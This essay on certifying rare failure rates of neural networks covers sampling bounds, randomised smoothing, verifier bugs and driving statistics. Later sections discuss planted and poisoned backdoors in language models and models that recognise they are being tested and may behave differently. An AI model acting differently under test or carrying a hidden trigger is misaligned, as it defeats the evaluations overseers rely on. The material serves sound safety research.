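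*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that someone has to choose the score. The method learns a score from examples of failures and normal behaviour, and the paper also applies it to language models. On 100 images of digits, the true failure rate under random changes averaged 0.40%. The method's estimates were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a standard version of splitting gave 0.96%. However, plain sampling can easily measure failures this common, and the method needs labelled failures to learn from, which an engineer may not have for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

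SCARCE also guarantees that, whenever the engineer stops, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true rate, with confidence 1 − δ. This limits overestimates, but a safety claim needs a limit on underestimates. At 99% confidence, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ implies that the true rate is at least 10⁻¹¹, but gives no upper limit.

### A test that could settle the question

To test these methods properly, researchers need networks with known failure rates of 10⁻⁹ or less and with failures in places that the score does not point to. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) comes close to meeting the first requirement, with test problems whose true failure rates are exactly 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². At 10⁻¹², methods that use gradients were clearly more accurate than those that only run the model. But the model is linear, so it has a single failure region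 and the gradient points straight at it.

Researchers could build a harder test by adding a failure to an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network for which a verifier has proved a property. If the altered network violates the property only when each of its five inputs lies in a chosen interval covering 1.6% of its range, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁹ under a uniform distribution. About a dozen extra ReLUs can add this failure and leave the output unchanged everywhere else, except in a thin margin around it. Researchers could also widen the margin so that the score slopes towards the failure, and find out how much of this guidance each method needs. Repeating each method with the failure in many different places would show how often its claimed 99% confidence bounds are correct.

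Researchers can't learn from artificial failures how often training produces isolated ones. They would need to find the rare failures of small trained networks with a verifier, calculate their probabilities, and check whether following the score leads to them. They could start with the eight rare violations in the collision network. Rare-event methods could replace proof in many cases where plain sampling is too slow, provided that following the score leads to nearly all such failures. If many are isolated, only a verifier can rule them out at these rates.

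## Are inputs drawn by chance or chosen?

Every sampling bound, including those from rare-event methods, holds only for the input distribution the tester chose. Inputs in deployment can differ from that distribution because conditions change or an attacker picks them. Some AI systems can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

### What a shift does to a bound

Let D(x) be the density of inputs in testing and U(x) their density in use. Suppose that no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, so that U(x) ≤ k · D(x) everywhere. Then

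p in use = ∫ 1[x violates the property] · U(x) dx ≤ k · ∫ 1[x violates the property] · D(x) dx = k · (p in testing).

A shift can therefore multiply the bound on the failure probability by up to k. The increase is largest when all the failures lie among the inputs that became k times as likely. For example, restricting the toy network's input a to values below 0.1 makes those values ten times as likely and raises the failure rate from 5.9% to 57.5%, just short of the tenfold limit.

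Night scenes might make up 2% of a camera network's test images but 40% of the images it processes in use. Night images are then 20 times as likely in use as in testing, so k is 20. After 4,603 tests without a failure, the engineer can claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the test mixture but only 1 in 50 for actual use. To claim 1 in 1,000 for actual use, the engineer would need about 92,000 failure-free tests with the old mixture, or 4,603 with a mixture that matches use.

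A tester who doesn't know the right mixture of inputs may never see the ones that matter. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of someone who drives only in a snowy region, in a car that its developers rarely tested in snow. Suppose 1 test image in 10,000 shows snow. A tester who draws 1,000 images then has a 90% chance of seeing no snow, and would need about 46,000 draws for a 99% chance of seeing at least one snowy image. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use based on the 1,000 images will be wrong on average by more than a fifth of the difference that snow could make to that risk.

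Engineers can deal with snow by collecting more pictures of it, but an attacker can use the same input every time. For continuous inputs, any single point has probability zero in testing, so no finite k exists. On a computer, k is finite but too large to be useful, because a tester who draws 224 by 224 pixel colour images uniformly has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ of drawing a given image.

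### Why random noise rarely finds an attack

Webb and colleagues concede that a failure rate may be the wrong measure against an effective adversary, who needs only one counterexample, even one with negligible or zero probability. The distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

Anderson and Sojoudi go further in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, where they call random noise and attack "disjoint" settings that need different methods. A worst-case analysis can reject a network whose rate of random failures is tolerable, and a certificate for random noise may fail completely against an attacker.

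A change chosen by an attacker can be much smaller than a random change and still cause a wrong answer. The size of a change to an image can be measured by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the image's values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the region of wrong answers begins at distance d from the image, behind a flat boundary. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs a change only slightly longer than d.

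Random noise spreads over all 150,528 values of the image, so typically only 1/388 of its length points towards the boundary (388 is the square root of 150,528). Gaussian noise with a typical length of d, the length of the attack, therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−388), or about 10⁻³²⁶⁹⁰, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 1 draw in 1,000 to cross, the noise must be about 126 times as long as the attack.

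Random tests can still help to rank images by how easy they are to attack. The sampling tool PROVERO, from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, can search for the largest perturbation size at which only about 1 random change in 1,000 alters the answer. The researchers compared this size with the smallest successful change found by each of two standard attacks, using 25 images for each of 38 networks. The average correlation was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other. The averages for the five large photograph classifiers were 0.72 and 0.65, and the lowest value for any network was 0.39.

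If the boundary were flat, the correlation would be perfect, because both sizes would be proportional to d. The results therefore suggest that the boundaries around ordinary images are often fairly regular. But the size that PROVERO finds is not a safe distance, since an attack may succeed with a change a hundred times smaller. The researchers warn that the two measures differ, and note that one network can have more counterexamples overall than another even though its nearest one is further away.

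### Randomised smoothing: a worst-case claim from random samples

Sampling can support a claim about every small change to an input if the engineer changes the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a "smoothed" classifier from any existing one. The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. It runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the class predicted most often.

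An attacker who changes the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. This is a shift of distribution like the ones above, but here the engineer chose the distribution and knows exactly how the shift can change it. Let w be the winning class's share of the votes before the attack, with the number of votes taken to be unlimited. In the worst case, all the votes for other classes come from copies on the far side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The share that remains for the winning class is then

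Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) − r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 99%. The class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means as long as

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(w).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, it is 1.16. A change of length 0.5 would leave the class with at least 91% of the votes, and no change shorter than 1.16 can take away its majority. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about the original classifier. They assume nothing about its size or structure, so the method works for networks too large for any verifier to handle.

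Nobody can take an unlimited number of votes, so the engineer has to estimate w. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 new copies, count the votes for that class and calculate a lower confidence limit for w. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula for the radius; otherwise they issue no certificate. In their experiments this took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph.

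The number of votes limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit for w at confidence 1 − δ is only δ^(1/n), as in the zero-failure rule. At 99.9% confidence this gives:

| Votes, all for one class | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 10 million | 4.8σ |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) therefore choose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so they make it with a second smoothed network and certify it separately. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half of the allowed error.

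The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of test photographs that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The 2019 column uses the best noise level for each radius. The other three columns come from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 votes per photograph.

| Radius | 2019 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Noise chosen per image |
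|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | – | 34.8 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 0 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

Much of the progress since 2019 comes from better networks. The newer systems remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reconstruct noisy pictures, and then classify the result with a second network. The two networks have 857 million parameters in total. At every radius up to 1.5, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better on these photographs than choosing the noise level for each image. The fixed σ scores zero at a radius of 2.0 because the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 votes is 3.2σ, or 1.6.

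Certified accuracy can also mislead. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certified at every radius on every image where that answer is right. The paper recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

### How much protection a certified radius gives

An attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change a single value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by only a third of a step. Making the whole image one step brighter is a change of length 1.5.

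The certificate therefore leaves out many changes that nobody would notice. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to software that recognises copies of known images, such as banned material that someone uploads again. The researchers certify a radius of about 0.3, but the certificate doesn't cover rotation, cropping or changes of colour, so they had to test those separately.

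Proof gives better results than smoothing for small changes to every value of a small image. For the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier, a verifier proved 66.0% of the photographs robust when every value could change by up to 2/255. For a separately trained network of the same design, the figure was 35.5% at 8/255. To cover all such changes, smoothing needs a radius of 0.43 in the first case and 1.74 in the second. The best smoothing results listed by Sun, Mao and Vechev at the nearest larger radii are 57.0% at 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75. This comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing because its certificates also cover larger changes to a few values.

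A smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to one in a thousand certificates could be false on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents networks with deterministic certificates, calls this rate unacceptable where security is critical and objects that reducing it takes many more votes. But when all votes agree, tripling their number reduces the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion without changing the radius.

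A more serious objection is that the system has to take a vote on every input it receives, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and the classifier declined to answer on 12% of them because the vote was too close. With 10,000 votes it declined on only 1%. Declining can be as dangerous as answering wrongly when a camera steers a vehicle, and an attacker can force the system to decline often, even within the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to a tie.

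### Faults that someone planted

The attacker may also be the person who trained the network. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by running the network. The trigger works like a digital signature, which is easy to produce with the secret key and practically impossible without it. For some training methods, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor.

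Suppose a random input contains a valid trigger with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A sampling bound of 10⁻⁹ on this network's failure probability would be correct, but the holder of the key could still make the network fail at will. Rare-event methods can't help either, because an almost valid signature has no more effect on the network than a random one, so no score can guide the search towards the trigger.

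*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who can only tamper with training data are more limited. If the hidden rule reaches the network only through the labels of the training examples, the network must have learned the rule from those labels. A defender who has the weights, knows the training procedure and holds as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

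Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded together as the number of examples grew. Both did no better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, in which the developer controls the randomness in training or the weights themselves. The defender in Kaneko's argument also needs examples of the trigger, so someone has usually already found the attack. Kaneko accepts that obtaining these examples is a separate problem. The theorem still applies to a client who has only a finished network and a clean test record.

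Smoothing gives partial protection, because its guarantee holds for any original classifier, even one from a dishonest developer. If the client adds the noise and counts the votes, no trigger within the certified radius can change the answer, though a trigger outside that radius still can.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may detect from a prompt's wording or setting that the prompt is part of a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cites Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, as reporting that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised tests of its alignment.

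Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and let s be the share of test prompts that it takes for real use. If the prompts are otherwise typical of use, then

p in testing = s · (p in use),

so the factor k is 1/s. If the model takes 1% of the prompts for real use, 4,603 tests without a failure support a failure rate in use of at most 10%, not 0.1%. Supporting 0.1% takes about 460,000 tests. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough.

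The tests may still be independent of one another, but they violate the assumption that tests are drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The snowy road example had the same problem, though there the developers could count the images that contained snow. Here the tester has to find out which prompts the model treated as tests.

It is difficult to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. One approach is to ask it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives models 200 items from evaluations and 200 from deployment, and asks which is which. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The score leaves out answers that name neither category, so a model that answered only 50 items and got 45 right would score 90%. A high score also shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model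 may not behave differently as a result.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures in eight experiments on 37 open models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant, and the paper concludes that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. In the one robust link, models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to prompts framed in terms of safety (a correlation of −0.79), regardless of model size. If the measures disagree this much, a tester can't simply take one of them as the value of s.

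Researchers have also tried to suppress evaluation awareness during tests, for example by altering a model's internal activity. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* argues that the overall amount of suppression is a poor target. Models interpret tests in different ways, and those that think a request is testing their capabilities are more likely to comply. Removing every sign of awareness could therefore make a model look either safer or less safe.

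Srivastava treats recognition as a general limit on testing, but its strength depends on what the tester can do. A tester who only draws from a fixed set of prompts faces the same problem as with the snow. For a tester who can write new prompts, the proved minimum error is much smaller, at most 0.0025 percentage points when the trigger covers 1 input in 10,000. Srivastava's stronger result for such testers requires the trigger to depend on a secret that exists only where people use the system. Without such a secret, testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real requests.

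### What a proof would have to cover

Some of these threats have remedies other than proof. More representative tests can deal with a change in conditions, smoothing can deal with small changes to an input, and realistic tests can make tests harder to recognize. None of these protects against an attacker who can choose any input from a large set, with or without the key to a planted trigger. The engineer then needs to know that no input in the set causes a failure, which only a proof can establish.

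A proof can protect against a backdoor that nobody can detect. If finding a trigger would require forging a signature, a verifier won't find one in any reasonable time. But a sound verifier can't prove that the network is safe either, because it isn't. A client who accepts only networks with a finished proof is therefore protected against every planted fault that would violate the proven property on the inputs the proof covers. However, the client must also reject networks with no planted fault if they are too hard to verify.

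A proof of safety against an attacker must cover every input the attacker can supply. Proofs of local robustness around test photographs aren't enough, since an attacker can start from a different photograph or make a larger change. For a controller with two to six bounded inputs, a verifier can sometimes cover the whole input range. For a camera, the proof would have to cover every picture of a road sign with stickers on it, and nobody knows how to define that set formally. To rule out the possibility that a system behaves differently when tested, a proof must cover inputs both with and without signs of a test, and it then holds whether or not the system can tell them apart.

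The property also has to describe the harm. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, concern only the position the sensors report. If an attacker falsifies the sensor data so that an aircraft directly ahead appears to be far away, the network can give the right advice for the false position, and the two aircraft may collide even though the property holds. To rule out such a collision, the proof would also have to cover the sensors and what an attacker can do to them.

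## How far a proof can be trusted, and what tests add to it

The argument so far has mostly treated a finished proof as certain. But a verifier is a large program that rounds its numbers and may contain bugs, and it analyses a mathematical description of the network rather than the software that will run in use. Each of these has led to false proofs. (Errors in the stated property or in the model of the surroundings limit both methods, because testers judge outputs by the same property.)

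### Rounding

Computers usually keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation, whereas most verifiers reason as if the network used exact numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which this difference matters. They used the complete verifier MIPVerify on two small classifiers, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs:

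1. Take an image that the verifier has proved robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the answer.
3. Add random noise of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the changed image, keep whatever brings the answer closer to flipping, and repeat up to 1,000 times.

The tests ran five implementations of the same network on 32 images from each of two collections. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a violation that the verifier had ruled out. The implementation with the largest rounding errors had violations on 25 of the 32 photographs.

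Ordinary proofs are much less likely to fail this way, because the experiment used only images at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 would leave a margin for numerical error, but Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because nothing guarantees that the error stays small, and someone who designs the network can enlarge it. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors inside the verifier. When Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tried it on several verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World*, MIPVerify and two others that rely on numerical optimisation gave wrong results.

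### The verified network and the deployed one

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can give a false assurance about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues use a neuron that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact answer is 1, which 64-bit arithmetic also gives. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so the answer is 0. An attacker can use this neuron as a switch. A digit classifier with this switch got 98.11% of its test images right at one precision and 0.11% at the other. None of the ten verifier set-ups in the experiment reliably detected the fault.

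The order of additions can also determine whether a network works correctly. On one graphics processor, a second network got 0.11% of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All the verifiers detected this problem, but they all missed a harder-to-detect version that fails only under a few unusual orders of addition.

A few tests would expose a network that gets 99.9% of its inputs wrong, if the testers use the same hardware, precision and batch size as in service. Tests can therefore reveal faults in the deployed software that a proof about the exact network does not cover. They would probably not have exposed the harder version, which behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried.

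### Bugs and contradictory answers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, looked for ordinary programming errors in verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere. This left 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find, and any proof of correctness that covers one of them is false.

The 2023 version of the verifier Marabou returned 29 false proofs. Two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, returned up to ten each, depending on their settings. These two used the same software library, which wrongly assumed that two settings of an averaging layer were always equal. The developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct. Under the main scoring rule in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks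 Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), an answer counted as incorrect only if one tool disagreed with all the others, so two tools with the same bug would not have been penalized.

The more recent competitions require any tool that reports a violation to provide a counterexample. The table totals the results of all tools on the main set of benchmarks.

| Competition | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
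|---|---|---|
| 2025, counterexamples must violate the property exactly | 13,112 | 62 |
| 2025, counterexamples may miss by 10⁻⁶ | 12,679 | 495 |
| 2026, all tools except Agate | 24,126 | 180 |
| 2026, Agate | 254 | 955 |

The two rows for 2025 come from the same answers. Kaulen and colleagues scored them twice because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. With the small tolerance, 433 more answers were scored as incorrect. All were supposed proofs, and 382 of them came from a single tool. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped using counterexamples that count only with the tolerance as evidence against another tool's proof.

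Agate is an unfinished tool by a single developer. Many of its errors may not be false proofs, because the count of incorrect answers includes missing counterexamples and Agate produced none that were accepted. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect answer and 3,164 correct ones. Five of the 13 tools had no incorrect answers, including the AI-written vibecheck.

These counts don't give the rate of false proofs, because a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The scoring also allows more errors than a safety engineer would accept. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, so its total is positive if fewer than 1 in 16 of its answers are wrong.

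A quick result does not deserve extra trust. In the tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, nearly all incorrect answers came within the first few seconds of a 15-minute limit, while correct ones were spread across the full 15 minutes.

### Certificates and careful arithmetic

One remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. The three-ReLU spike shows how this works. Suppose the property is that t is at most h, and take the case in which only the first unit is active. The verifier has to show that these three statements can't all be true:

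- t − x + a = 0 (the network's formula in this case);
- x − a − h ≤ 0 (the range of x in this case);
- h − t < 0 (the property fails).

Adding them gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The certificate lists the multiplier for each statement, here 1, 1 and 1, and the checker only has to do the addition. A full certificate contains one such list for every case in the proof, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover all the inputs.

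For the top-row ACAS Xu property, the proofs needed about 37,000 splits per network, and so about as many lists. If each list has roughly 1,000 multipliers, the certificate takes up about 300 megabytes. Checking one case uses each of the network's 13,000 weights about once, so the whole check needs around half a billion multiplications. That is little work compared with the 2.7 hours the proof took on average, although exact fractions make each multiplication slower. These figures are minimums, because the certificate must also justify any limits the verifier tightened along the way.

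*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) describes the same trade-off for proofs about ordinary software. Reducing each large step to a few basic rules can lengthen a proof exponentially, but a shorter record needs a more complex checker, which someone has to verify. Engineers can avoid the extra time during development by producing certificates only for the final version. For neural networks, Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory certificates as a long-term goal of the competition.

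Another remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers say that their verifier, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding errors. It gave no incorrect answers that year and solved 85% as many queries as the winner, so a verifier can use careful arithmetic and still be competitive. Jia and Rinard think fully exact solvers are unlikely to be fast enough.

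Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation in the deployed network and having the verifier reproduce them exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding the result removes any error. Both remedies can still leave a gap between the network in exact arithmetic and the deployed one.

### The probability of perfection

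After all these precautions, an engineer may be 90% or 99% sure that a proof is right, and therefore that the component never fails on the inputs the proof covers. The remaining 10% or 1% is the engineer's doubt about the proof, not the share of inputs on which the component fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a component "perfect" if it will never fail however long people use it, and they treat a proof as evidence for the probability that the component is perfect.

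Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of this probability. It can be the share of perfect programs among all those that similar methods might have produced, or an assessor's confidence that a particular program is perfect. The second meaning is used here, and q denotes that confidence.

Suppose the component then passes n independent tests drawn from the input distribution. If it is imperfect and has failure probability p, it passes them all and fails on the next demand with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the next demand fails is

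(1 − q) · E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] / (q + (1 − q) · E[(1 − p)ⁿ]),

where E is the average over the assessor's beliefs about p if the component is imperfect. Nobody can state those beliefs with much confidence, so we take the worst case. A component with a large p would probably have failed a test, and one with a tiny p is unlikely to fail next time. The product p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest in between, at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is at most 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. The denominator is at least q. The probability that the next demand fails is therefore at most

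(1 − q) / (q · e · n).

The last row of the table shows the result without a proof, for an assessor who initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Confidence in perfection (q) | No tests | 10,000 clean tests | 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 0.1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99% | 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
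| 99.9% | 0.001 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No proof, uniform prior | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

With 90% confidence in the proof, a million clean tests bring the bound to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, some 24 times lower than the tests alone would give. Reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 41 million tests instead of a billion. Without any tests, the same proof supports only a bound of 10%.

The proof makes a larger difference over a long period of use. After a million clean tests, the assessor without a proof gives the component a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving another ten billion demands. With a proof and q = 90%, the assessor gives it at least a 90% chance, because a perfect component survives any number of demands.

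Zhao's thesis supports the general approach, since it also uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit what the assessor is willing to state. This makes some results very conservative. For example, tests without failures need not raise q at all, because the remaining 10% of belief could all be assigned to failure rates too small for the tests to reveal. Zhao therefore also considers "quasi-perfection", in which the failure probability only has to be negligible.

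As with any sampling bound, the result holds only if the tests match real use.

### Where the confidence comes from

The weakest part of this calculation is q. If the right value is 50% instead of 90%, the bound is nine times too low, and a series of clean tests would not reveal the mistake.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection plausible for a small, carefully verified program. They attribute a tenth of that chance, 1 in 10,000, to errors in the proof software. Most of the rest comes from mistakes in writing the formal statements, which they consider the dominant risk, and from gaps between the verified design and the running program. These figures are judgements, and they concern established theorem provers rather than neural-network verifiers.

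The record of neural-network verifiers does not yet support such figures. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 proof in 10,000 is false would take about 30,000 proofs checked against independently known answers, with no errors found. If a verifier produced no false proofs on the 206 hidden counterexamples, that result would support an error rate of at most 1.5%, and only for networks like those in the test.

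### A proved backup for a tested system

An engineer who can't prove anything useful about a large network may still be able to prove that a simple backup works. Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems in which either of two channels can make the system safe, as at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might have been able to claim it was perfect.

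Multiplying the failure rates of two tested channels is an unsafe way to estimate how often both fail together. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel then has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the channels fail independently within the hard demands, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives 1 in a million.

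This difficulty disappears if the second channel is possibly perfect, as in Littlewood's example of a simple backup with a proof. Once we know the main channel's failure rate and the probability that the backup is imperfect, a hard demand tells us nothing more about the backup. The probability of system failure is therefore at most

P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

With 1 in 1,000 for each, this gives one in a million, whether or not some demands are hard.

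In practice, an assessor doesn't know these two probabilities, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a third term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that such a fault makes the whole system fail. The bound becomes approximately

C + P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

With C at 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels tenfold would reduce the product from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby see British limits on reliability claims as a reason not to set C much lower.

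A backup also adds false alarms, since either channel can shut the system down when there is no danger. A false shutdown may do little harm in a power station but can be dangerous in a moving vehicle.

For a learned component, the main channel could be a large image network with a tested failure rate, and the backup could be a controller small enough for a verifier to check. The backup must recognise danger and reach a safe state by itself. If both channels depend on the same camera, a dirty lens can disable them together, and that risk belongs in C.

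### The missing record

Assessors could base q on experience if they knew how often proved properties later turned out to be false. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini remarked that nobody collected such data.

Researchers could start with the verification competitions, whose networks, properties and results are public. They could recheck old proofs with newer verifiers and count the contradictions. This would give a minimum rate of false proofs, since the newer verifiers would also miss some errors. One competition benchmark already has known answers, because its designer built the networks from 100 logic problems, half of which have a solution. This benchmark can reveal bugs, but its artificial networks may not be typical.

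To support 99.9% confidence in new proofs, researchers would have to follow up about 3,000 comparable proofs and find none false. They would also have to test the deployed networks, because rechecking a certificate can't reveal whether the deployed network uses different rounding or a different batch size from the one in the proof. Developers would need to report every in-service failure of a proved component, its cause, and the number of proved components that had not failed.

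## What failure rates real uses demand, and whether enough testing can be done

Whether a failure is too rare to sample depends on the failure rate a use requires and how quickly tests accumulate. In driving, for example, every mile is a test for minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths at once, and these occur at very different rates.

### The forecast for self-driving cars

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles would be enough. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. If each mile is a test, the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence gives

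n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. If they are only 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles.

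The same formulas give much smaller mileages for common events. Driving 3.9 million miles with no failures is enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles is enough for the rate of reported crashes.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' death rate by test-driving them before release. That has held up so far. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, drove most of its miles after it had started carrying passengers. But its fleet is far larger than the 100 cars in their forecast. At the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, and driving 8.8 billion takes 42 years.

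The billions also depend on the assumption that the cars are only slightly safer than people. Suppose they cause 80% fewer deaths. After 578 million miles, they could have had up to two fatal crashes and still support the claim, at 95% confidence, that they are safer than human drivers. They would have an 87% chance of staying within that limit. (This counts one death per fatal crash.)

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the minimum falls to 214 million miles.

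### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum applies only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise it to 435 million. Waymo does not count fatal crashes separately in its published comparison, so we can't assume there were none. The company considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths.

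For less severe crashes the evidence is strong. Waymo compares its record with the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. From its published percentages and differences, we can work out the counts:

- about 183 crashes with any injury, against 1,024 for human drivers;
- about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 437;
- 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58.

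Three is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If we take the human figure as exact, the 95% upper limit for Waymo is about 7.8 crashes, still 87% fewer than 58.

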